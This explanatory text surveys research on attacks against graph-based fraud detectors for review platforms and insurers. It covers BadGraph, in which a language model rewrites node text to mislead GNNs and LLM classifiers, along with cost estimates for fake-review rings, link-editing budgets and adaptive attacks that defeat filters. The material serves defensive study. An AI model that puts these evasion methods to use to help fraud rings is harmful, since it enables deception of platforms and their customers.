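A ring can rewrite its own target reviews as well as add new ones. BadGraph, a program described in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), changes both a target's text and its links. It finds nodes very unlike the target, and a language model picks one of them to link to and one existing link to remove. The model then rewrites the target's text around a keyword from the new neighbour, so that text and links point to the same wrong label. The next table shows accuracy on a graph of products. DeepSeek-V3, a language model,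 reads a description of each node, while the two GNNs receive the text as numbers from a smaller language model.

| Victim | No attack | Text only | Links only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.1 | 60.2 | 75.2 | 55.8 |
| GCN | 87.3 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 77.6 |
| GraphSAGE | 87.1 | 80.7 | 73.5 | 58.6 |

DeepSeek-V3 relied mainly on the text and the GNNs relied more on the links, so the combined attack did best against all three. On Cora, the combined attack brought DeepSeek-V3 down from 71.9% to 17.0%, and rewriting the text alone brought it down to 25.6%. A language model that reads each node may therefore resist injected neighbours, as in the WTGIA tests, but still be easy to fool by rewriting the target's text.

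These figures probably overstate the number of real errors, because a paper's title may really belong to another field once a program has rewritten it around a keyword from that field. A fake review is still fake after the ring rewrites it, but the same change of wording might not make it look honest.

Richer text features offer some protection. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, combined eight ways of encoding text with three GNNs and tested the 24 resulting models against nine poisoning attacks. The models with language-model features lost less accuracy than a baseline with simple word features. This was also true on papers published after many of the language models came out, so memorised answers don't explain the advantage. Changing both text and links did more harm than changing either alone, as with BadGraph.

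BadGraph cost about $0.0009 per node, so text for the 25 attack reviews that MonTi used on an average YelpChi ring would cost about two cents. Human readers would offer little protection. Even before language models, people did only slightly better than chance at recognising hotel reviews that crowd workers had invented, according to *TH-GNN* (2026). Software can look for statistical traces of machine writing, but these disappear if the fraudster paraphrases the text or controls how the model chooses its words.

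None of these experiments involved a real fraud ring. They tested how well models assign topics and product categories, and are evidence of what rings could do with language models, but not of how often they do it. An attack node also needs more than text. A review needs an account the platform trusts, and a claim needs a policy, a premium and often a doctor or garage to support it.

### What fake reviews earn

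Misclassification rates count every target equally, but a ring cares about money. Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector called Nash-Detect around this difference. They estimated a restaurant's revenue from its ratings, using coefficients from an earlier economic study of Yelp:

$$f(v) = 0.035\,\left(\bar{g}_v - \bar{g}\right) + 0.036\,\bar{g}_v^{E} + 1$$

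Here $\bar{g}_v$ is the average rating of restaurant *v*, $\bar{g}$ is the average over all restaurants, and $\bar{g}_v^{E}$ is the restaurant's average rating from "elite" accounts, which Yelp recognises for frequent, high-quality reviews. The datasets did not record elite status, so the team treated every account with more than ten reviews as elite. The 1 in the formula is baseline revenue. The ring's gain is the change in *f* caused by the fake reviews that remain after the detector removes the most suspicious ones.

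Researchers simulated attacks on three sets of Yelp reviews, after removing the accounts already labelled as fraudulent. In each attack, a ring posted five-star reviews to promote restaurants.

| Dataset | Reviews | Elite accounts the ring controls | Restaurants promoted | Fake reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YelpChi | 67,395 | 100 | 30 | 450 |
| YelpNYC | 359,052 | 400 | 120 | 1,800 |
| YelpZip | 608,598 | 700 | 600 | 9,000 |

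The ring could choose from five posting strategies. With Singleton, it opens a new account for every review. With Random, it posts from a randomly chosen elite account. With the other three, it posts from the elite account that currently looks least suspicious. IncBP measures suspicion from the links and behaviour around the account, IncDS from the density of its neighbourhood, and IncPR from the account's behaviour alone.

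These strategies were tested against five detectors. GANG and SpEagle pass suspicion along links, fBox looks for small groups of suspicious links, FRAUDAR looks for dense blocks, and Prior scores behaviour without using the graph. Each detector removed the most suspicious 1% of all reviews, which on YelpChi was more than the total number of fakes. The table shows the ring's gain on YelpChi.

| Strategy | GANG | SpEagle | fBox | FRAUDAR | Prior |
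|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IncBP | 4.89 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 1.42 | 4.91 |
| IncDS | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.91 |
| IncPR | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 3.07 | 4.91 |
| Random | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.91 |
| Singleton | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Elite accounts earned the ring about eight times as much as new ones. Only FRAUDAR reduced the gain noticeably, and only against two strategies. Those two may reuse the same few accounts, which would create dense blocks. A ring that knew the platform used FRAUDAR could switch to IncDS or Random and lose nothing.

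### Why high recall can leave the gain intact

For every detector except FRAUDAR, the ring's gain fell only slightly as recall rose from 0 to 80%. This is partly because detectors can reach high recall by catching reviews from new accounts, which add little to the gain. It is also partly because the formula uses an average, which does not depend on how many reviews it includes.

Suppose a restaurant has 85 reviews averaging 3.5 stars, none from elite accounts, and the formula counts the missing elite average as zero. A ring then posts 15 five-star reviews from elite accounts. The overall average rises by 0.225 to 3.725, which adds 0.008 to the ring's gain, and the elite average rises from 0 to 5, which adds 0.18. If the detector removes 12 of the 15 fakes, the overall average remains 0.05 above its original level and the elite average is still 5. The detector's recall is 80%, but the ring's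 gain falls only from 0.188 to 0.182.

The result changes if the restaurant already has elite reviews. With five of them averaging four stars, the attack raises the elite average to 4.75, for a total gain of about 0.035. Removing 12 of the fake reviews then cuts the gain by more than half, to 0.015.

The published figures suggest that most of the targeted restaurants had no elite reviews. Elite accounts gained the ring about 4.3 more than new accounts did, or 0.14 per restaurant if the total covers all 30. Dividing that by 0.036 gives an average rise of about four stars in the elite rating, and a restaurant that already had an elite rating could hardly rise that far on a five-star scale. The experiment is sound evidence that recall and the ring's gain need not move together, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the formula treats restaurants with no elite reviews.

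### Choosing detectors by playing a game

Since no single detector stopped every strategy, Nash-Detect combines all five. It multiplies each detector's score by a weight and adds the results. To find the weights, Dou and colleagues set up a game between a simulated ring and the platform:

$$\min_{q} \max_{p} \sum_{v \in V_T} \max\left\{0,\, \mathrm{PE}(v; p, q)\right\}$$

The ring chooses *p*, the probability of using each posting strategy, and the platform chooses *q*, the detectors' weights. PE is the ring's gain from restaurant *v*, and $V_T$ is the set of promoted restaurants. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its choice alone.

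The two sides played 50 rounds. In each, the ring drew a strategy for every restaurant and posted its reviews, and the platform removed the top 1%. The program then made the more profitable strategies more likely. It also adjusted the detector weights to give higher scores to the fakes that had escaped, counting each according to its share of the gain. A missed elite review therefore affected the weights far more than one from a new account. The ring soon gave up on Singleton but kept switching between the other strategies. The platform's weights stabilized, with FRAUDAR's high and fBox's low.

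In the final test, the team gave the ring new accounts, kept the same restaurants and drew the strategies with equal probability. On YelpChi and YelpNYC, the ring gained less on average against Nash-Detect than against any single detector or an equally weighted combination. On YelpZip, FRAUDAR alone did better than Nash-Detect. More of the ring's accounts there had over 100 reviews, and their posts formed large dense blocks that FRAUDAR easily found. Nash-Detect had learned its weights on different accounts and gave some weight to detectors that were less useful there. The team concluded that the training games should include more varied accounts and products.

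In further tests on YelpChi, the ring spread its reviews over 15 days and mixed four-star with five-star ratings, or posted one-star reviews to harm competitors. Nash-Detect always kept the effect below the worst case for a single detector. That limit is easy to meet, because the worst case for every detector in the table was about 4.9, close to the largest effect any strategy achieved. The weights also protect only against mixtures of the five strategies in the game, and a ring may develop a different one.

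### When an attack on an insurer pays

Nash-Detect leaves out the ring's costs. For insurance, a rough calculation can include them. An attack pays if the extra payouts exceed the cost of the attack claims:

$$\Delta N \times P > n \times c$$

Here Δ*N* is the number of additional fraudulent claims that escape detection, *P* is the average payout, *n* is the number of attack claims and *c* is the cost of each. On LifeIns, MonTi used 19 attack claims to hide about 0.6 more fraudulent claims per ring from GAGA. The attack would be profitable only if each attack claim cost less than 0.6 / 19, or about 3%, of the average payout. If that payout were £10,000, the policy, medical visit and paperwork for each attack claim would have to cost less than roughly £300 in total.

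The limit is looser if the insurer also pays the attack claims, whether those claims are false or genuine but small, and tighter if they lead an investigator to the ring. The trade-off is better for the ring with reviews, because a fake five-star review that hides an accomplice also promotes the restaurant.

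## When using a relation is worse than ignoring it

How hard it is to change a link depends on the relation. Reviewing a popular restaurant links a fake review to hundreds of honest ones with very little effort, while posting from an old, trusted account is hard. In *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026) assigned each relation separate difficulty values for adding and removing a link, then asked when a platform would do better to ignore a relation altogether.

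They studied evasion attacks that change the links of fraudulent nodes. For a single node, the budget *B* limits the changes as follows:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(c_r^{+} b_r + c_r^{-} k_r\right) \le B, \qquad k_r \le K_r$$

On relation *r*, the attacker adds $b_r$ links and removes $k_r$ of its $K_r$ links to accomplices, the only links it can remove. Each addition uses $c_r^{+}$ of the attacker's budget, and each removal uses $c_r^{-}$. These amounts represent relative difficulty, not money, and only their ratio to the budget matters.

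The table shows the prices for YelpChi in two scenarios. In one, new accounts are cheap to open. In the other, the platform verifies identities, so both kinds of change to same-user links are costly.

| Relation | How a ring adds a link | How a ring removes a link | Cheap accounts (add / remove) | Verified accounts (add / remove) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Same user | Posts from an account with a history | Uses a fresh account for the review | 2 / 0.5 | 25 / 25 |
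| Same product, same month | Reviews the product that month | Posts at another time | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |
| Same product, same star rating | Gives that rating | Gives a rating that works against the campaign | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |

When accounts are cheap, an attacker with a budget of 2 can give a fake review two same-rating links or one same-user link, or remove four of its same-user links.

### The trust trap

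A detector is in a "trust trap" if it beats its graph-free counterpart on clean data but does no better than that counterpart under attack. If Δ is the AUC of the graph detector minus that of the graph-free one, the condition is

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} > 0 \ge \Delta_{\text{attack}}(B)$$

where the attack is the worst one the budget allows. The smallest budget that meets the condition is the trap threshold. The graph-free detector's own AUC stays the same throughout, because the attacker changes only links.

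The threshold also depends on whether fraudulent nodes can share a budget. Under a per-node budget, each node can spend up to *B* and can't transfer what it doesn't use. A ring, however, can pool its resources and spend them where they do the most damage. Suppose a graph-based detector has an AUC of 0.90 on clean data and 0.50 when every fraudulent node spends two units, while a graph-free detector has an AUC of 0.80. If the ring spends two units on each of a quarter of its nodes and nothing on the rest, the graph-based detector's AUC becomes 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80, so an average of half a unit per node is enough to eliminate its advantage.

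In general, the share of fraudulent nodes that the ring has to attack is at most

$$f^{*} = \frac{A(0) - A_{\text{free}}}{A(0) - A(B)}$$

Here *A*(0) is the graph detector's clean AUC, *A*(*B*) is its AUC when every fraudulent node uses an attack budget of *B*, and $A_{\text{free}}$ is the graph-free AUC. A ring that picks its most vulnerable members needs an even smaller share. The formula assumes that changing one node's links does not affect other nodes' scores, and treats all the fraudulent nodes in the test set as one ring. That ring is far larger than the groups of about five reviews that Choi and colleagues studied.

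### Exposure

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim measure the danger of a relation by its exposure, which is the most that one unit of budget spent on the relation can change a node's score. For a one-layer GNN that averages each relation separately, the exposure to added links is at most

$$\frac{\Lambda \, \lVert W_r \rVert \, D}{c_r^{+}\,(d_r + 1)}$$

The size of the relation's learned weights, $\lVert W_r \rVert$, shows how heavily the detector relies on that relation. Λ is the sensitivity of the final score, *D* is the largest possible distance between a new neighbour's features and the current average, and $d_r$ is the number of neighbours the node already has. Exposure is therefore high when the detector relies heavily on a relation that is easy to change and gives the node few links.

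For example, suppose a relation has a weight of 0.5 and each added link uses 2 units of the ring's budget. Each neighbour is described by one number, where 0 is neutral and negative values look honest, and the model treats an empty neighbourhood as 0. If a node has no neighbours and the ring adds one at −0.8, the neighbourhood average drops from 0 to −0.8 and the score drops by 0.4, or 0.2 per unit of budget. If the node already has nine neighbours that average 0, the same link lowers the average only to −0.08 and the score by 0.04, or 0.02 per unit. To lower this node's average even to −0.4, half the drop in the first case, the ring would need nine new links, which would use 18 units of budget.

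Results on Tolokers, a graph of crowd workers linked by the tasks they shared, follow this pattern. The goal is to find workers the platform banned. Under an attack limited to two changes, R-GCN, a GNN with separate weights for each relation, had an AUC of 0.103 for banned workers with one or two links, 0.420 for those with three to nine, and 0.743 for those with ten or more.

The formula is better at ranking nodes by damage than at predicting the amount of damage. In tests of single changes on the benchmark graphs, the score never moved by more than the bound, but the median change was at most about 6% of the bound. For added links on YelpChi, the bound and the measured damage had a rank correlation of 0.95. The bound ranked nodes poorly for removed links, where the damage depends on which accomplices a node has.

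### Why removing links can be the cheapest attack

When links to accomplices are the main evidence against a node, removing them can take much less of a ring's budget than diluting them with honest neighbours. The fraudulent review in the earlier example has four accomplices scored 0.9 and one honest neighbour scored 0.1. If all five links are same-user links, a ring with cheap accounts and a budget of 2 can remove all four links to accomplices, which lowers the neighbourhood average from 0.74 to 0.1. With the same budget, it could add only one link to an honest neighbour, which would lower the average to 0.63. Getting the average below 0.3 this way would take more than 11 added links and a budget of over 22.

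Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim found the same pattern in a synthetic graph of 6,000 nodes, for which they could calculate the threshold of a simple linear detector. Its "identity" relation gives each fraudulent node four neighbours, 80% of them fraudulent. A "behaviour" relation gives it ten neighbours, 55% of them fraudulent, and a third relation gives it 30, of which 25% are fraudulent. The cheapest successful attack removes all the identity links to accomplices, 3.2 on average, and adds 0.72 behaviour links. If changing an identity link costs $c_{\text{id}}$, the trap threshold is

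$$B_{\text{trap}} = 3.2\, c_{\text{id}} + 1.45$$

If changing an identity link uses 0.5 units of the attacker's budget, a budget of about 3 is enough. The budget needed rises as each change uses more, reaching about 30 when a change uses roughly 9 units. Beyond that point, disguising a node in the other two relations uses less of the budget, so making identity links harder to change gives this detector no further protection.

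At a budget of 3, the linear detector does worse using the synthetic graph's links than ignoring them. A detector with different weights could still benefit from the links until the budget reached about 26, when the attacker could cancel the evidence from every relation. Training on clean data leads the linear detector to rely too heavily on links that an attacker can change using little of the budget.

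### Requiring a minimum number of links

Since nodes with few links are the most exposed, a detector can use a relation only for nodes that have at least τ links of that type and judge the others without it. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim call this rule a degree gate and compare it with two common alternatives, either dropping the relation or reducing its weight for all nodes.

They prove that a gate beats both alternatives in a simplified graph where some nodes have no links on an informative relation and the rest have *d*. If the attacker can afford *b* added links per node, the gate helps when

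$$b < \tau \le d$$

The attacker must also be unable to remove enough links to take a connected node below the gate, or to add enough new ones to cancel the relation's evidence at that node.

Suppose the gate is set at three links, and a node with no links has a budget of 2. If each link costs 1, the node can add only two, so the detector continues to ignore the relation for that node. If each link costs 0.5, the node can add four and pass the gate, which then gives no more protection than having no gate. Setting the gate above *d* doesn't help either, because the detector then ignores the relation for the connected nodes too.

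Gates rarely helped on actual data, and the gains were small. The team tested them on 17 relations, three of them synthetic, with two cost scenarios and five budgets. Gates clearly improved results in 14 of the 170 cases, all on two relations. One was YelpChi's same-user relation, where 82% of the fraudulent reviews had no link and the AUC rose by up to 0.021. The other linked simulated payments made with the same card, and its AUC rose by up to 0.061. Gates never helped when the attacker's budget was large enough to pass them. They made results worse in 22 cases, by up to 0.022, because the best gate on the validation data was not always the best on the test data.

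### Results on five benchmark graphs

The main experiment used the YelpChi, Amazon reviewer, Tolokers, FDCompCN and S-FFSD graphs. FDCompCN links 5,317 Chinese listed companies through investments, suppliers and customers. About one in ten of these companies committed financial-statement fraud. S-FFSD contains 77,881 simulated card payments, linked by card, merchant, location and type.

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim trained six types of graph detector on clean data and compared each with a graph-free model of the same kind. They then attacked every fraudulent test node with several methods and kept the lowest score. They tested two scenarios on each graph, the first with attack budgets of 2 and 20 and the second with a budget of 20. In the second scenario, changes to one relation, such as same-user links on YelpChi or investment links between companies, used more of the budget.

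This gave 90 combinations of graph, detector and setting. In 58 of them, the graph detector did better than its graph-free counterpart on clean data but worse under attack. In another 30, it had no meaningful lead on clean data and also did worse under attack. It stayed ahead under attack in only two combinations, both on YelpChi with verified accounts.

The next table gives the AUCs on YelpChi. The trees in the fourth row received a separate neighbourhood average for each relation.

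| Detector | Clean | Cheap accounts, budget 2 | Cheap accounts, budget 20 | Verified accounts, budget 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Graph-free network | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| R-GCN | 0.915 | 0.043 | 0.009 | 0.639 |
| R-GCN with adversarial training | 0.866 | 0.679 | 0.591 | 0.834 |
| Trees with neighbourhood averages | 0.960 | 0.442 | 0.200 | 0.924 |
| Graph-free trees | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
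| CARE-GNN | 0.846 | 0.773 | 0.720 | 0.808 |
| BWGNN | 0.902 | 0.593 | 0.425 | 0.868 |

R-GCN's AUC of 0.043 is far worse than guessing. YelpChi reviews have many links, but most fraudulent reviews have no same-user link, so if one is added, it alone determines the average for that relation. Adversarial training, which includes attacked examples in the training data, raised the AUC to 0.679, still below the graph-free network's 0.836.

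CARE-GNN lost the least under attack of the clean-trained models in the table, but on clean data it led the graph-free network by only 0.010. It was also tested against fewer attack methods than R-GCN and the trees were, so its true worst case may be lower.

The formula for $f^{*}$ roughly estimates how common such attacks must be before using the links does more harm than good. For R-GCN with cheap accounts and a budget of 2, the threshold is (0.915 − 0.836) / (0.915 − 0.043), or about 9% of the fraudulent reviews. For trees with neighbourhood averages, it is about 5%. A platform that expects attacks to stay below the threshold for its model would still get a higher average AUC by using the graph, though the attacked reviews would be very hard to find. Adversarial training changes this trade-off more for the trees than for R-GCN. It gave the trees a clean AUC of 0.962 and an attacked AUC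 of 0.919, so ignoring the graph would be better only if rings attacked more than about 63% of the fraudulent reviews.

A shared budget did even more damage than the formula predicts. In a single run on YelpChi, an average budget of half a unit per fraudulent review lowered R-GCN's AUC to 0.673. Without sharing, half a unit is not enough to add even one link. When coordination also used up half a unit for each attacked member, the AUC was 0.723, still well below the graph-free network's.

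The results for the other four graphs in the cheap scenario with a budget of 2 are below. Arrows show the AUC before and after the attack.

| Graph | Graph-free network | R-GCN | Graph-free trees | Trees with neighbourhood averages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 0.975 | 0.976 → 0.739 | 0.977 | 0.986 → 0.971 |
| FDCompCN | 0.715 | 0.631 → 0.003 | 0.789 | 0.785 → 0.473 |
| S-FFSD | 0.788 | 0.878 → 0.325 | 0.845 | 0.869 → 0.551 |
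| Tolokers | 0.740 | 0.811 → 0.649 | 0.734 | 0.818 → 0.524 |

The loss varied widely. On Amazon, the attacked trees scored only 0.006 below the graph-free ones. The links in FDCompCN gave no benefit even on clean data, yet R-GCN's performance on that dataset collapsed under attack. Depending on the relation, between 70% and 91% of the fraudulent companies had no neighbours, so one new link could determine the whole average over a company's neighbours.

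These attacks used existing nodes as the new neighbours. In a separate test, the attacker created 1,000 fake accounts that copied the features of honest nodes, with small random changes, and linked them to its targets. Each link used 1 unit of the attacker's budget, and creating the accounts used none. With a budget of 2, the trees with neighbourhood averages fell to an AUC of 0.058 on YelpChi, compared with 0.444 in the same run when the attacker used existing nodes. R-GCN was already so badly affected that the fake accounts made little difference.

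Retraining on attacked data can help, depending on how the fraudsters choose their neighbours. In one test on YelpChi, every fraudulent node was disguised before training and used to attack again afterwards. When these nodes had all linked to the same few honest-looking reviews, R-GCN learned to recognise the pattern and reached an AUC of 0.976, but it reached only 0.601 when they had spread their links over many honest reviews.

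### Which relation to harden

A platform can make links harder to manipulate by, for example, verifying identities, checking for paraphrased text or requiring companies to disclose their owners. This helps only if it blocks the attacker's easiest route. A linear detector that uses all three YelpChi relations does worse than one that ignores them at an attack budget of 1, whether changing a same-user link takes 2 or 25 units of that budget, because the attacker can change the easier same-month and same-rating links instead. If the detector uses only same-user links, verification raises this threshold from 2 to 25. A platform that pays for identity checks may therefore need to stop relying on its more easily manipulated relations to benefit from them.

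Exposure is a quick way to choose which relation to harden. To calculate it for each relation, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim changed one link at a time, divided the largest drop in each fraudulent node's score by the price of the change, and averaged the results. They then hardened the relation with the highest exposure.

Suppose two relations have the same distance *D* and sensitivity Λ. Relation A has a weight of 0.6, a price of 10 and no existing links at the node, so its exposure is 0.6 / 10 = 0.06. Relation B has a weight of 0.3, a price of 1 and two existing links, so its exposure is 0.3 / 3 = 0.10. The platform should harden B, even though its detector relies more on A.

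To test the rule, the team hardened each relation in turn, making it almost impossible to manipulate, and recalculated a linear detector's trap threshold. The table shows how often each rule picked the relation that raised the threshold most when hardened.

| Rule for choosing a relation | Best choice, out of 16 cases |
|---|---:|
| Highest exposure per unit of cost | 15 |
| Cheapest to change | 7 |
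| Most informative on clean data | 5 |
| Exact analysis that gives all changes the same price | 4 |
| Largest weight in the detector | 4 |

Hardening a single relation left the threshold unchanged in 85% of the trials, so the choice of relation matters. Only one of the 16 cases used a real graph, YelpChi with verified accounts. The rule also worked less well for trees with neighbourhood averages, picking the best relation in only two of five graphs, though hardening the relation it picked still raised the trees' AUC under attack by 0.089 on average. The evidence for the rule is strong for linear detectors on synthetic data, but much weaker for the detectors that an insurer or marketplace would probably use.

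### Protecting nodes instead of relations

An earlier defence assigned prices to nodes. Liao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Value at Adversarial Risk*, gave the defender a fixed amount of protection to spread over a graph. Changing a link costs the attacker the sum of the protection at its two ends, whether the change adds the link or removes it. Their method, RisKeeper, looks for the best allocation by solving

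$$\min_{c}\; \max_{E'}\; L(E') - \lambda \sum_{(m,n) \in E'} (c_m + c_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{(m,n) \in E'} (c_m + c_n) \le \epsilon$$

The set *E′* contains the links the attacker changes, *L* is the detector's resulting error, $c_m$ is the protection of node *m*, and ε is the attacker's budget. The constant λ sets how much the attacker cares about costs. RisKeeper simulates an attack, increases protection around the changed links, and repeats. A GNN sets the protection levels, so nodes with similar features and positions get similar levels.

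Liao and colleagues tested it on two graphs of scientific papers and two of Amazon products. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on two of these four graphs after an evasion attack with the smallest budget they used.

| Allocation of protection | Cora (papers) | Amazon Photo (products) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| Random | 57.3 | 80.1 |
| More for nodes with few links | 74.3 | 82.6 |
| Equal for every node | 74.6 | 85.4 |
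| RisKeeper | 79.5 | 87.4 |
| No attack | 81.1 | 92.7 |

Most of the benefit came from having any protection, and allocating it carefully added a few points. When the attack budget on Cora tripled, RisKeeper's lead over equal protection shrank from 4.9 points to 2.1.

In these tests, giving more protection to nodes with few links worked no better than protecting all nodes equally, even though nodes with few links are the most exposed. This may be partly because the formula Liao and colleagues used for this comparison reduces protection exponentially as the number of links grows, leaving well-connected nodes with almost none.

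RisKeeper also fits fraud detection less closely. Its attacker tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph, while a ring wants to hide particular nodes. The ring also owns those nodes, so the platform can't easily stop it from changing their links. The platform could still make honest accounts or doctors harder to link to. But RisKeeper works with one relation and treats adding and removing a link as equally difficult, so it can't represent a ring that can easily open new accounts but has trouble borrowing trusted ones.

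### Choosing relations automatically

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim also built CARS-D, a procedure for choosing which relations a detector should use. It takes the prices and the attacker's budget as given. It estimates from the training data how well each relation would hold up under attack, then produces two candidate detectors, one that uses a subset of the relations and one that also has degree gates. It attacks both on validation data and keeps the one with the higher AUC, or the graph-free detector if that does better than both.

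On the five benchmark graphs, CARS-D chose the graph-free detector in 82% of 225 selections. Its average AUC was never more than 0.002 below that of the graph-free detector, as expected given how often it chose that detector. CARS-D helped most clearly where one relation was hard to manipulate. On YelpChi with verified accounts, it raised R-GCN's AUC under attack from 0.639 to 0.897, above the graph-free network's 0.836. With tree-based detectors, it reached 0.952, compared with 0.935 without the graph.

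A simpler procedure, which attacks a detector for every possible subset of the relations, matched CARS-D in all 50 comparisons on these graphs but took about twice the computing effort. It becomes impractical with many relations, because 12 relations have 4,096 subsets. On synthetic graphs with 4 to 12 relations, CARS-D beat the graph-free detector by 0.112 on average, compared with 0.076 for a version that gave every change the same price. But when the team added six artificial relations to three of the real graphs, CARS-D gained nothing, probably because the new relations carried little information beyond the nodes' features.

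Ignoring the graph also makes detection worse when nobody attacks. On Tolokers, the trees' clean AUC is 0.818 with links and 0.734 without them. The gap was larger on S-FFSD when the team trained models on the earliest payments and tested them on the latest, as a company would have to do. The trees scored 0.820 with links and 0.593 without. Under attack with cheap cards and a budget of 2, the version with links fell to 0.186, so both choices were poor. However, S-FFSD is simulated, and real fraud may change differently over time.

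### How far the results apply to a real ring

In the main experiment, the attacker knows the detector, all the fraudulent neighbours of its nodes, and which labelled nodes are honest. Hiding the labels made almost no difference, but hiding the detector weakened the attack. In one run on YelpChi with a budget of 2, attackers using a surrogate model lowered R-GCN's AUC to 0.237, compared with 0.055 when they knew the detector. For trees with neighbourhood averages, the figures were 0.742 and 0.444. Both detectors still did worse than their graph-free counterparts. On Tolokers, the surrogate attack left them slightly ahead of those counterparts, and they fell behind only when the budget rose to 20.

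The attacker also edits links one at a time, which a ring cannot do on a review platform. In another test on YelpChi, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim made the attacker change a review's account, rating or date, and the program then rebuilt all the review's links. With cheap accounts and a budget of 2, R-GCN's AUC fell from 0.916 to 0.520, and the trees' from 0.959 to 0.777. Both still scored below their graph-free counterparts, but the losses were much smaller than when the attacker could choose links freely. The linear detector did not fall below its graph-free counterpart until the budget reached 5. With verified accounts and a budget of 5, R-GCN stayed slightly above the graph-free network, and the trees only matched their graph-free counterpart.

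A graph-free detector looks safe in these comparisons partly because the attacker does not change the nodes' features. When fraudsters could also change each standardised feature by up to 0.1, the AUC of graph-free trees on YelpChi fell from 0.933 to 0.661. Trees with neighbourhood averages, which faced both the feature changes and the link attack, fell to 0.292. Ignoring the graph was still better, but not a complete defence. If links are hard to change, they can help catch fraudsters who alter their features.

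The prices are the greatest uncertainty. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim chose them as plausible scenarios and did not estimate any from company data. To test whether the trap depended on these choices, they drew random prices from wide ranges. The linear detector was in the trap in 95% of the cases where links helped on clean data. This supports the general finding, but an attacker needs only one very cheap change, and most of the random draws included at least one.

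In *The Feature-Space Illusion*, Frankart, Simonetto and Cordy (2026) measured the cost of an attack by the actual transactions it required. They attacked fraud detectors on a graph of 633,244 Ethereum payments, and their attacker, which could be a ring with several accounts, had to create valid transactions. Attacks on GATv2, a later version of GAT, succeeded 78.4% of the time with only two or three transactions, whose cost was negligible compared with the proceeds of the fraud. GraphSAGE resisted 85.2% of attacks. It was also less vulnerable than GAT when Choi and colleagues attacked basic GNNs on insurance claims. Blockchain payments are much easier to create than insurance claims, so attacks on insurers may cost more.

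A wrong price estimate can leave the defender with a detector that does worse than one that ignores the graph. In one test on YelpChi with a budget of 2, CARS-D chose relations for trees assuming that the platform verified accounts. When accounts were cheap instead, the AUC was 0.417, compared with 0.933 for graph-free trees. In a wider test with linear detectors, price estimates were typically wrong by a factor of two or three, and the chosen detector did worse than the graph-free one in 11 of 40 cases. Planning for the lowest plausible prices avoided these failures once the range was wide enough to include the true prices, but CARS-D then gave up nearly all the benefit of the graph, and its average gain over the graph-free detector was zero.

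## Hardening the detector

A company that wants to keep using links as evidence can filter out suspicious ones, train the detector on attacked graphs, or build a detector whose labels provably can't change under small attacks. The hardest test for any of these defences is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

### Filtering links between dissimilar nodes

The simplest filters remove links between dissimilar nodes. Jaccard-GCN does this before the GNN runs. For nodes with yes-or-no features, it divides the number of "yes" features that two nodes share by the number that at least one of them has:

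$$J(u,v) = \frac{|X_u \cap X_v|}{|X_u \cup X_v|}$$

If two claims have 12 distinct "yes" features between them and share three, their similarity is 0.25. Jaccard-GCN deletes the link between them if the similarity is below its threshold.

GNNGuard, which Xiang Zhang and Marinka Zitnik introduced in 2020, measures the cosine similarity of linked nodes' current descriptions in every layer of the GNN. It drops the links that score low and gives more weight to the neighbours that score high. It also carries over part of each link's weight from one layer to the next, which keeps the weights stable.

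Attack nodes that resemble the target can pass both these filters and CARE-GNN's. Suppose a detector describes each node by two numbers and labels it fraudulent if the second is larger. The target is (0.6, 0.8) and each attack node is (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so almost any filter would keep the link between them. If the detector then averages the target with two such attack nodes, it gets about (0.73, 0.67) and labels the target honest.

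### What adaptive attacks did to filters

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. They then attacked seven defences, including Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard, that covered the main types. Each attack used full knowledge of the model, its weights and the data, and added and removed links in two graphs of scientific papers.

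The team measured robustness by summarising each defence's accuracy over a range of attack budgets. Robustness was 40% lower on average under attacks tailored to each defence than under attacks designed on an undefended GCN. Almost half the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN. The first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop. The first on SVD-GCN, which reduces the graph to its main patterns, took three days, but changing 2% of the links in one graph then reduced the model's accuracy on it to below 24%.

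Attacks that deleted links worked unusually well against GNNGuard. This is a particular concern with fraud rings, because a filter can remove suspicious links but can't restore those the ring has cut.

Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked single nodes and also the whole test set at once. The attack on the whole test set resembles a ring's because one altered graph has to work for many targets, but it aimed to cause as many errors as possible rather than to hide a chosen group. The closest test of filters against rings is still MonTi's attack on CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, which succeeded on the news graph even though the surrogate model it used had no filter.

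*GPromptShield* (2026) describes how to train a detector to recognise any link that does not fit the original graph, using links produced by attack programs as training examples. The detector is an alternative to filters based on a single property, such as similarity, which an attacker can imitate. It may still miss attacks that differ from its training examples.

### Why filtering suits fraud graphs badly

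Filtering does little harm in a graph of scientific papers, where linked papers usually share a topic. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that models that were more accurate on clean data also tended to be more robust. Their result is a poor guide to fraud graphs, where links often join nodes with different labels (heterophily). Bahi surveyed twelve fields that use GNNs and concluded that heterophily weakens the same models in almost all of them.

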